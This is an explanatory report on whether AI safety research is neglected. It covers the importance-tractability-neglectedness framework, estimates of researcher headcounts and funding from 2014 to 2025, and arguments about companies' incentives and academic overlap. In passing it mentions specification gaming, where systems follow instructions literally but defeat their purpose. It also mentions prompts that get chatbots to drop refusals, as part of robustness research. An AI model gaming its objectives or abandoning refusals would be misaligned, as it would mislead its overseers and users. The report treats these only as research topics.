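# Is AI safety research neglected? Staff, money and research effort in companies, governments and universities

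## What counts as AI safety research and what "neglected" means

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Someone might use a system to design a weapon, or a system might fail in a way its makers did not foresee or pursue goals nobody wanted it to have. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as reason better, write better code and work longer without help. For years, people who worry about the dangers have said that safety research is neglected, meaning that very few people do it and it gets very little money. Others reply that the usual counts leave out most of the people who do the work, or include the wrong work, or that money is no longer what the field lacks. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "safety research" and "neglected" in different ways.

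Five kinds of employer pay for AI safety research. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. They have the newest models and a great deal of compute, the computing power needed to train, run and study them. Smaller firms sell testing, monitoring and security, or do research on contract. Governments run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and fund research elsewhere. Universities employ professors and doctoral students, who mostly choose their own topics and publish what they find. Nonprofits, such as METR, which measures what AI models can do unaided, rely largely on donations. A single study can involve several of these employers, as when a doctoral student on a nonprofit's grant tests a company's model, so it is easy to count the same work twice.

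### Where safety research stops

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps a system withstand attackers and unusual situations. Monitoring research looks for problems such as misuse, hidden functions or goals that emerged in training. Alignment research tries to make the system pursue what its developers or users intend. Systemic safety research addresses risks in the system's surroundings, including malicious uses of AI and poor judgement by the institutions that handle it. The division is based on a rule of thumb from safety engineering that risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Alignment lowers the hazard, monitoring lowers exposure to it, robustness lowers vulnerability, and systemic safety addresses all three.

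So far this looks tidy. The trouble starts with work that makes a model safer and more capable at the same time.

Whether training on human feedback counts as safety research makes a large difference to the size of the field. In this method, people read two answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those marks, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. The method has a safety purpose, because nobody can write down a rule for everything that makes an answer honest or harmless, but people can often recognise it. People also prefer accurate summaries and code that runs, so the training makes the model a better product too. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that training on such preferences can amount to making a model more intelligent in general, since "users prefer smarter models". If the engineers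 who do this work are safety researchers, then any company with a popular chatbot has a sizeable safety staff, even if it didn't set out to hire one. Excluding the work would also exclude many papers on alignment.

Making a model robust to attack raises the same difficulty. Researchers look for inputs that break the model, such as a picture with a few altered pixels or a prompt that gets a chatbot to drop its refusals, then train the model on what they find and attack it again. Few people would deny that this is safety work, but a company selling the chatbot wants it for commercial reasons. Part of the gain also comes without any safety work, because pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, tends to improve both accuracy and robustness. The same is true of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. When Hendrycks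 and Mazeika plotted it against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the more accurate models were generally better at it. A laboratory can therefore report progress on a safety measure just by building a better model. Presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress is called safetywashing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's remedy is for researchers to report both how much a method improves a safety score and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. They count a method as a clear gain only if it shifts the balance towards safety. This is a sensible way to judge a finished method, but it is much less useful for counting people, because nobody can classify a research team by its results before it has any. Counts of staff and money have to go by purpose, which is easy to claim. People who agree on the facts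 can therefore reach different counts. Someone who goes by purpose may count the whole human-feedback team, while someone who goes by effect might count two or three of its projects.

### The three ratios

The technical sense of "neglected" comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness), Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University, gave it a mathematical form in 2014. Many people know it from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* (2016, since revised), which the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours wrote for readers choosing what to work on.

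The framework aims to estimate the marginal return, which is the good that the next dollar or person would do, rather than the average return so far. Since the marginal return is hard to guess directly, the framework splits it into three ratios.

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

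Multiplying the ratios cancels "percentage of the problem solved", which is the denominator of the scale ratio and the numerator of the tractability ratio. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar. In an invented example, solving 1% of a problem saves 50 lives, raising the budget by 1% solves another 0.1% of the problem, and $1 million is 1% of the current budget. An extra $1 million then saves 50 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 lives.

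The algebra proves nothing about the world. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, notes that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros, which would also cancel. The case for splitting the estimate up is practical. Hardly anyone has a feel for how much danger $1 million of alignment research would remove, but people can at least argue separately about how bad the danger is, how much doubling the budget would help, and how big the budget is now.

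### Why the next dollar is worth less in a bigger field

Let R be what a field already spends. One more dollar raises spending by a fraction 1/R, so the neglectedness ratio is 1/R for any field whatever. That much is arithmetic. For the *value* of the dollar to fall as 1/R, scale and tractability also have to hold steady while the field grows. Going from $10 million to $20 million must do about as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million. A total that rises by the same amount with every doubling is a logarithm, so the total value V of a field's work is

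V = k ln R + c

where k and c are constants, k being larger for problems that are bigger or more tractable. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve:

dV/dR = k/R

To explain why each doubling should do the same good, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously. About as many cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as cost $10 million to $100 million, and a problem's difficulty has no link to the value of solving it. If people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold step up in difficulty costs ten times as much as the one before and brings roughly the same benefit. He excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others. As evidence, he cites new drugs in the United States, which regulators approved at a roughly steady pace while research spending grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that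 pattern, though he allows that other causes may be at work. In his 2016 talk *Effective altruism as mining for gold*, he says the first book on superintelligence was a bigger deal than the 101st will be.

An extra $1 million increases spending by 1% in a field that spends $100 million and by 0.01% in one that spends $10 billion. If doubling either budget would solve 10% of that field's problem, the extra money would solve about 0.14% of the problem in the smaller field and about 0.0014% in the larger one. If the two problems are equally serious, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning in a scoring table, where a problem gets 6 points for neglectedness if annual spending on it is $100 million and 2 points if it is $10 billion. Every two points represent a factor of ten in spending.

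The hundredfold figure is less certain than it looks. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. AI safety is a new field by most standards. If value grows with the square root of R, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/√R, so a hundredfold gap in budgets between two such fields would make only a tenfold gap in the value of the next dollar.

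It also matters whether R means this year's spending or all spending to date. Cotton-Barratt uses the running total in one version of his model and the annual budget in another. If spending grows at a steady rate, either figure can be calculated from the other. A field whose budget doubles every year has spent twice this year's budget in total, while a field growing at 5% a year has spent about twenty-one times this year's budget. Two fields with the same budget today may therefore have very different amounts of past work behind them, and comparing only annual budgets makes the faster-growing one look more crowded than it is.

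### What can go wrong with the framework

The first dollars spent on a problem are often not the most useful, although everything above assumes they are. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes animal-welfare problems that seemingly nobody was working on, such as baitfish and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. He first saw this neglect as an advantage, then came to see it as a disadvantage too, because the first people into a cause have to pay its set-up costs. *Neglectedness is overrated* adds that political support can attract more support, as each new protester makes a demonstration harder to ignore. 80,000 Hours concedes that returns may rise at very small scales but holds that they normally diminish across a whole problem. According to the EA Forum page, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder have since proposed a more general framework that replaces neglectedness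 with "leverage", a measure of how existing work changes the value of additional work. This framework also works when returns are constant or rising.

*Against neglectedness* raises a version of this worry about AI. It separates problems where each bit of progress does some good from problems where progress does no good until the solution is complete. It gives friendly AI as a possible example of the second kind, if any small deviation from a correct design would still end in disaster. In that case, early and late hours of work are worth the same, because the solution needs both, and returns don't diminish. This would be a serious objection if anyone knew how many hours the solution needed, but nobody does. Cotton-Barratt's model covers this case, a single all-or-nothing problem of unknown difficulty. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, the chance that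 the next dollar solves the problem is roughly proportional to one over the money already spent, which is the 1/R rule applied to the probability of success.

Some problems are neglected because they are hopeless, such as building a perpetual motion machine. According to 80,000 Hours, low spending is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. It gives ageing as a doubtful case, because very few institutes study it directly, partly because many scientists think it too hard. Cotton-Barratt's formula allows for this by including the probability that the problem will ever be solved, so a tiny probability makes the whole estimate tiny. Otherwise, he reckons, uncertainty about how much work remains rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten. But the framework does not supply the probability. People who know alignment research have to judge whether it can succeed,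 and the size of its budget is weak evidence either way. *ITN 201*, a 2025 critique by a sympathetic user of the framework, suggests that even unlimited technical alignment research could not reduce the risk from rogue AI to about zero. If so, alignment money can solve only part of the problem people usually have in mind when they rate its importance.

The most important objection for AI concerns where people draw the field's boundary. *ITN 201* describes a common mistake in which people define a problem broadly when they estimate its scale but narrowly when they add up the resources spent on it. For example, they estimate the large benefit of important institutions making saner decisions, then count only the few people whose job title is "improving institutional decision-making", leaving out everyone else who makes institutions saner. People can easily make the same mistake with AI safety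 by taking the whole danger from AI as the problem and then counting only researchers who belong to a particular community or use a particular word for their work. The two fields in the worked example, at $100 million and $10 billion, could be the same field measured first with a narrow boundary and then with a broad one that includes human feedback and commercial security. The choice of boundary can therefore change the neglectedness term a hundredfold, even when people agree on the facts.

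In principle, a narrow or a broad count of effort can lead to the same result. 80,000 Hours count only direct effort, by people who consciously work on the problem, and leave out indirect effort, such as biomedical research that happens to shed light on ageing. They then lower the problem's tractability score because others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. A narrow count makes neglectedness look high and tractability low, and a broad count does the reverse, so the product of the two should be about the same. This works only if people also adjust tractability, which those who cite only a small headcount have not done.

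### Three meanings of "neglected"

Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowded", because some people call a problem "neglected" when they mean that it should get more resources. In arguments about AI safety, "neglected" has at least three meanings.

"Neglected" can mean that safety research has few people and little money in absolute terms. The amount of these resources is R in the formula, and the early headcounts of AI safety researchers counted the people.

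"Neglected" can mean that safety gets little compared with capabilities research. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who define neglectedness as how relatively underexplored a problem is, write that advancing general capabilities is "obviously not neglected". *Everything is neglected*, an essay aimed at donors, criticises such comparisons because any cause looks underfunded next to something that gets enough money, such as ice cream, on which Americans spend $15 billion a year. Capabilities research is a better comparison because it uses the same researchers and chips as safety research. It also produces the systems that safety researchers then have to make safe, so they have less time when it speeds up. But the ratio still doesn't show a donor what another dollar would achieve. Safety spending could grow tenfold, with the easy projects already done, and still be a small fraction of what companies spend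 on making models more capable.

"Neglected" can also mean that safety research gets less than the best amount. *Everything is neglected* dismisses this sense too, since nearly every good cause gets less than it would in an ideal world. But a government setting a budget needs to know the best amount, and economic models can help estimate it. In Cotton-Barratt's simplest model, which has a single funder, spending should continue until a dollar of research this year is worth no more than the interest from keeping it another year. If interest is 3%, and there is at least a 50% chance of a solution before the field has done a thousand times as much work as it has so far, the best total spending to date is about twice the yearly benefit of a solution. For AI safety, that benefit is the value of an averted catastrophe. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% will therefore get a very different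 answer from people who put it near zero, and counting researchers won't resolve their disagreement.

A field can be neglected in one of these senses but not in another. A tiny field may already be as large as it should be if its problem is minor or hopeless, while a large and fast-growing one can still be far smaller than the danger warrants. Cotton-Barratt makes the related point that climate change may deserve more of the world's money in total than some obscure problem, even if one person's next dollar would be better spent on the obscure problem.

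### Four ways to measure effort

People try to measure safety research by staff, money, compute or published papers. The 80,000 Hours scoring table has columns for dollars and full-time staff. When the two give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the one that shows more resources, so a problem with 1,000 full-time workers and $10 billion a year gets the score for $10 billion.

Staff counts are the most common measure. Careful counts use full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. These counts still miss engineers on product teams who do safety work under another title. They also weight everyone equally, although 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

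Measuring research effort in money lets us add up grants, salaries and computing bills. But a dollar pays for far more of a doctoral student's time than of a senior researcher's at a frontier developer, so ranking employers by budget can give very different results from ranking them by headcount. Companies also seldom publish what they spend on safety, and a nonprofit's grant to a university may appear in both organizations' accounts. The value of extra funding also depends on how many researchers there are, and vice versa. In a reply to *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggests treating a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. Under that formula, if funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, one more researcher adds twice as much to effective resources as before.

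Compute matters because some experiments need the largest models and thousands of chips, and a safety team can't make up for lacking them by hiring more people. But outsiders rarely learn how a company divides its compute, and one training run can serve both safety and capabilities. Measuring research effort by compute would also give almost no weight to work on theory, law or policy, which needs very little of it.

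Anyone can count published papers, but they first have to decide which ones are safety research, and a paper on human feedback is as hard to classify as an engineer who works on it. A count gives minor and major results the same weight. It also leaves out unpublished work, and some employers publish a larger share of their work than others. *ITN 201* warns against comparing fields by a "slice" of the total effort when that slice is a larger share of one field's total than of the other's. The same problem affects comparisons between employers. A university department that publishes nearly everything will look busier than a company that publishes one project in ten, even if the company has three times as many people on the work.

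## The case that AI safety research is neglected

People who call AI safety research neglected usually mean that the field is tiny, that capabilities research dwarfs it, and that it receives far fewer resources than the danger warrants. Many of them also think the work has to start early. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, made that argument to the Financial Times. Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, reports that some of Bostrom's critics thought controlling a superintelligent machine would be easy or would never be necessary, while others thought it impossible, so neither group saw any reason to work on it now. Bostrom thought it might be hard but possible, provided enough mathematically talented people started soon. He said he would recommend some of the same work whether the risk was 1% or 80%. He had earlier told The Register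 (2015) that faster economic growth might bring more investment in AI and so leave less time to prepare.

### The early figures

Also in 2016, Bostrom compared spending on AI safety with the resources of an ordinary office building. Someone driving out of a random city, he said, would pass hundreds of large office buildings, and in one of them a company might be designing a publicity campaign for a razor blade. Any one of those buildings had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety, an amount he called "less than a pittance". *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay, quotes this comparison as one of the claims that persuaded its author to take up the subject. Bostrom was exaggerating a little, if at all, because the best estimate for 2016 is $6.6 million, which would run an office of a few dozen well-paid professionals. The comparison no longer holds,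 since a single funder now gives about ten times that much in a year.

In 2017 Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe, while companies and others spent billions on making it more powerful. His estimate was probably right for the field he had in mind. At the end of 2016 the largest research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four safety researchers.

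Those staff figures come from Farquhar (2017), *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which is also the source of the $9.09 million that people often quote as total spending on AI safety. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (human extinction or something about as bad) from superintelligent machines. If an organisation also did other work, he counted only the share of its projects on AI safety.

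| Spending on AI safety, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Strategy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

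The widely quoted total is a forecast, and Farquhar called his 2017 data "a very loose guess". His charts show $10.5 million for the same year, partly because they include $1 million for a rationality-training group that the table leaves out. He estimated company spending by asking researchers how they divided their time and assuming that each full-time researcher cost $300,000, including compute, so the $2.1 million for companies represents seven full-time researchers. He warned that a researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would add about ten times as much spending to his figures, without necessarily doing ten times as much good. He also left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than superintelligence, which people who quote the total seldom mention.

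Spending has since grown a great deal, though estimates of how much vary. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2019 that AI safety and the prevention of catastrophic pandemics together received under $50 million a year. For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Those three alone gave about nine times Farquhar's 2017 total. 80,000 Hours' current careers guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, gives a deliberately high estimate of $1 billion a year for alignment and control, more than a hundred times Farquhar's total.

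### From 300 people to 400

By 2022, 80,000 Hours had raised its estimate of the number of people working on AI safety to about 300. A reader commenting on its profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, asked how the number could be so low after the issue had topped effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, replied that he had counted only people working directly on the problem, which excluded himself, his colleagues at 80,000 Hours and everyone still training for a career in the field.

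Stephen McAleese, who compiles statistics on the field, counted a total of 400 people in September 2022, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in governance and other non-technical work. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised his own estimate to 400 the following January, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000. People who repeated the figure generally left out the range, and Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI safety* page still says "only around 400 people worldwide". In March 2024 a forum user, Vaipan, asked whether anyone had updated the number now that so many new organisations existed. McAleese at first projected his 2022 figure forward, adding that growth at universities had probably been faster, and later produced a new count.

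In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities. He thought outsiders heard so much worry about AI that they assumed plenty of capable people were working on alignment, when hardly anyone was working on the hardest part of it.

The ratio depends heavily on who counts as a capabilities researcher. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, so a figure of 100,000 covers roughly the whole discipline, including people who have never trained a large model. 80,000 Hours now thinks that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI and about 1,000 work on alignment and control, which puts the ratio closer to 1 to 10. That is still lopsided, but a donor or government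 might respond to it quite differently.

### What 80,000 Hours says now

80,000 Hours currently publishes three estimates of how many people work on AI risks. Its careers guide says about 1,000 people research alignment and control, and only tens work on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. The organisation's list of the world's most pressing problems says fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks and calls the issue "hugely neglected".

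All three can be true, because each covers a wider field than the one before. But the figure of 1,000 is poorly supported. The guide's footnote cites McAleese's new total of 1,100, which includes 500 people who do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His count therefore supports about 600 technical researchers. There may well be 1,000, but only if he missed several hundred.

The headcount has grown at least twentyfold since 2017, from fewer than 100 people to a few thousand, though some of the increase comes from a wider definition. If returns were logarithmic and nothing else had changed, an additional person would now achieve less than a twentieth of what one did in 2017. 80,000 Hours still calls the field neglected because it thinks the danger has become much more urgent and because other problems get far more resources. The headcount alone could support that claim in 2017, but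 the claim now depends on how large one thinks the danger is, so people who doubt the danger have no particular reason to accept it.

Qureshi's staffing comparisons don't show that AI safety has too few researchers. She notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization more than 8,000. But those figures count all staff, including fundraisers, administrators and people who manage land. They show only that society pays far more people to look after nature and public health than to work on AI safety, which few would dispute.

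### How McAleese made his count

The most careful headcount so far is McAleese (2025), *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He searched for AI safety organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, also shared data with him. He visited the organisations' websites himself and recorded when each organisation was founded, when it closed if it had, what kind of work it did and how many full-time equivalent staff it employed.

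To estimate staff, he looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and who worked on them. He says the final number "is an intuitive guess based on this information". Team pages don't help with large companies, so for those he used published research agendas and included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability.

McAleese's technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs. Three have closed, which leaves 67 with 604 FTEs. They range from a single independent researcher to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 50 FTEs. His first version gave 620 FTEs, but a reader noticed that he had listed one organisation twice. For non-technical work he gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, although his published table has only 45 and 489. Adding the two FTE totals and rounding gives the 1,100 that others now cite.

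Many of those 1,100 people are not researchers. Going by the labels in McAleese's non-technical table, about 160 of the 489 people work at organisations that mainly do research. About 220 work at governance bodies, including 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator, and about 80 work for advocacy groups such as Pause AI. The technical list also includes training programmes and a shared office. A reasonable starting estimate for the number of people who do AI safety research, in the ordinary sense, is about 750, plus anyone McAleese missed.

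### Who is missing from the count

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" rather than the number working on AI safety. Many university researchers do safety work in departments that don't use the label. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone his count would leave out because she calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between running benchmarks and devising alignment methods. The critic replied that even a count of full-time specialists would miss people who work on safety full time but don't describe themselves that way.

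The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call their work AI safety. McAleese's technical list includes only one Chinese group, at Peking University. An English speaker using web searches was likely to undercount China, and nobody can say by how much without a separate search in Chinese. The critic also estimated that his own centre had about 18 FTEs, compared with McAleese's estimate of 10. Other readers thought the numbers for the large AI companies were too low, and McAleese conceded that those companies may also have many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

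McAleese's estimate also overcounts in places. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them did anything relevant to the risks of advanced AI, and that other broad institutes on the list probably had the same problem. McAleese offered to lower the figure.

One commenter tried to estimate the size of the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 technical researchers were working in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. The commenter suggested that he may have kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If he was still missing people at the same rate, the true number would be 50 to 100% higher than his latest count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

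McAleese called this a good observation but gave two other reasons for the change. He had included more organisations this time, which partly concedes the point. He had also changed how he estimated staff numbers for past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size, while in 2025 he used its current size for every year since its founding. He therefore counts as many safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010 as in 2025, even though Farquhar found only three or four people there at the end of 2016. McAleese agreed with another reader that his figure for 2015, about 50, was too high.

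This second reason removes much of the commenter's evidence, since the old totals would have risen even if McAleese had found nobody new. But the 2025 count may still be incomplete. The one centre whose own researcher checked its entry had 80% more people than McAleese had listed. A total of 600 to 1,200 people working full time on technical safety fits what is known. Including part-time work and work not labelled as safety could make the number much higher.

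### Why companies might do too little

People who think safety research is neglected say the field's small size matters more because companies lack good reason to expand it as the danger grows. They argue that some of the benefits of the research go to rivals, most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, and a company that slows down falls behind its competitors.

The first argument is that companies have a reason to underspend on general safety methods that anyone could copy. If a company publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, it pays the whole cost and its competitors can use the method for free. But much safety work, such as testing a company's own model or filtering what it says to customers, does little for anyone else, so companies have much less reason to underspend on it. Competitors can also copy ideas for making models more capable, and companies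 still spend heavily on those. And a company may want its rivals to be safer, since an accident at one of them could bring strict regulation for all.

The second point is stronger. Qureshi writes that AI companies develop the technology quickly "without fully accounting for the risks they impose on society". Suppose a hypothetical safety project costs $10 million, brings the company $4 million in better products, and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That reduction in risk saves the world $100 million in expected losses. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, say $500 billion, so the same reduction is worth only $5 million to them. Their total gain would be $9 million, less than the project's cost, so the company turns it down, although the world would have gained about ten times the cost.

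The gap shrinks or disappears when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that ordinary legal liability discourages every harm short of the existential, and that the commercial incentive to solve safety problems grows as systems become more capable, though perhaps not fast enough. The claim about liability goes too far, because damage well short of extinction can bankrupt a company. But companies have good commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from defaming people or leaking their data. Their leaders would also suffer in the worst catastrophes, and they know it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On this argument, we should therefore expect too little work on rare and enormous harms in particular,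 rather than a general indifference to safety.

A third argument is that competition pushes companies to neglect safety. In January 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned of a "harmful race to the finish" in which "safety gets cut". More recently Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he would rather risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence. 80,000 Hours adds that when a company uses chips for safety research, it can't use them to advance capabilities.

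Most safety research doesn't delay a release, though, because a safety team can work while other teams train the next model. It does use money, staff and chips, but the company only has to consider postponing the product when the team finds something bad. Competition therefore discourages companies from acting on safety research more than from doing it. It also affects which research they prefer to fund. The 80,000 Hours career review *AI safety technical research* notes that a practical safety method has to keep a system competitive with less safe ones. A company will gladly fund a method that doesn't reduce performance but will hesitate over one that makes its model slower or less useful.

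In 2014, companies spent nothing on the technical research Farquhar counted. Two years later they accounted for about a third of it, so commercial incentives did not keep them out. Those incentives are a good reason to expect less work on the largest risks than the public would want, but the argument doesn't show how much less. Governments often step in when markets produce too little of something, but Qureshi doubts that politicians will do so readily, since they answer to public opinion and face regular elections.

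### The case to donors in 2025

Donors can fund some of the work that companies leave undone. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the most prominent recent statement that they still fund too little in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025). It wrote that it could typically point other donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of its largest partner, the foundation Good Ventures.

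Open Philanthropy gave four reasons for other donors to fund the field. First, Good Ventures declines some promising grants, including some to conservative groups working on AI policy. Second, grantees need varied backers. A right-of-centre policy group gains credibility from right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from Europeans. Many grantees also want any single funder to supply less than half their budget, so a dollar from a new donor can allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. Third, Open Philanthropy gives a large share of the field's money and makes mistakes. It admitted that it had been slow to see how much more useful technical safety research was becoming, and was glad that another fund had acted sooner. Fourth, the field gets too little money for the size of the risk. Philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change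 in 2023, about 20 times what Open Philanthropy estimates they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

Only the last of these reasons is about total spending. The others show that too much of the money comes from one source, a real problem that new donors could fix even if total spending stayed the same. The figure of two to five times also compares one AI safety grant with another, so it doesn't show whether AI safety is a better cause than malaria. Open Philanthropy was also recruiting donors, as the article invites anyone with $250,000 a year to get in touch.

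The climate comparison is also hard to reconcile with the funding total in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Dividing $9 billion to $15 billion by 20 implies that philanthropists gave AI safety and security between $450 million and $750 million in 2024. The three funders in the overview gave about $81 million between them that year, and Open Philanthropy itself was the largest of the three. Either other donors gave several hundred million dollars or, more likely, the two totals cover different kinds of work. In either case, the larger figure is inconsistent with a claim that philanthropists give almost nothing.

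Open Philanthropy's better argument is that there are many more concrete funding opportunities than there were recently, because stronger AI models have given researchers new tools, more qualified people want to work on safety, and politicians have become more interested. The rule that each further dollar achieves less assumes that the list of useful projects stays the same while the budget grows. If the list has been growing as fast as the budget, the next dollar could do as much good as it did when the field was a tenth of the size. Someone who believes this can accept higher estimates of how many people work in the field and still call it neglected.

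## The case that much safety research goes uncounted

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that totals like Farquhar's and Wiblin's were too low. He said they left out academics whose ordinary research helps to make AI safe, whether or not those academics see it as safety work. Others have since made a similar argument about companies, which struggle to sell a model unless it is reliable and does what customers ask.

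### How ordinary AI research overlaps with safety research

Leech's argument depends on two overlaps. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes current systems safer, and some research on the safety of current systems will help with much more advanced ones. Robustness is the familiar example of the first overlap, and another is transparency research, which tries to show people what goals and properties a system has learned. Academics were already publishing a lot of transparency research. The researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI, and 6 of them relied on it.

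The second overlap is more controversial. Leech needs only the modest claim that at least some work on current systems will carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He also offers an even weaker version, in which the work helps indirectly, perhaps by producing tools for aligning later systems, bringing more people into the field or persuading doubters. Leech had found Victoria Krakovna's list of examples of specification gaming, in which systems follow their instructions literally but defeat their purpose, useful in talking to sceptical specialists. Few people would deny that some current work helps a little. That could be true even if almost none of it helped much, so we can't use the hypothesis to work out how many people to add to the count.

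Leech's examples show that the overlap exists. They include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behavior, and adversarial training, in which a system learns from inputs designed to cause errors. Academics developed both without any special concern for AGI, and alignment researchers later adopted them. Leech also cites the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

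Engineers had been doing safety research under other names for even longer. In 2023 a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam published *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. A commenter replied that such research had long been funded, but that it looked more like the work of the University of York's safe autonomy lab, or of the Assured Autonomy programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The commenter expected much of the new money to go to the kind of hazard analysis done on an aircraft before regulators let it fly. These engineers belong in the count under an ordinary definition of safety research, although Farquhar deliberately left them out.

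### Leech's formula

To find what share of the work by his 84,000 to 103,000 AI academics bears on advanced AI, Leech used the formula

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where

- SR = the share of all academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety
- C = the share of academic AI work that advances capabilities
- S = the share that is on short-term safety
- CS = the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety
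- SL = the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety

The first term covers capabilities research, which counts only if it helps with short-term safety and that in turn helps with long-term safety. The second covers research on short-term safety, which counts only if it helps with long-term safety. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives a headcount. Leech then discounts this by 80%, assuming that work not aimed at AGI is only a fifth as effective as work that is.

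He put his own guesses into a spreadsheet and told readers to replace them with theirs. For illustration only, take 90,000 academics, with C at 0.9, S at 0.03, and both CS and SL at 0.1. Then

SR = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.03 × 0.1) = 0.009 + 0.003 = 0.012

which is 1,080 people, or 216 after the discount. If SL is 0.01 instead, SR falls to 0.0012. That leaves 108 people, who count as about 22.

Whether 216 or 22 is a lot depends on how many dedicated researchers there were. Leech gives several rough figures. He knew of 37 people who worked on the problem full time among the 94 who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. A review of the field's output covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. The table uses the figure of 110.

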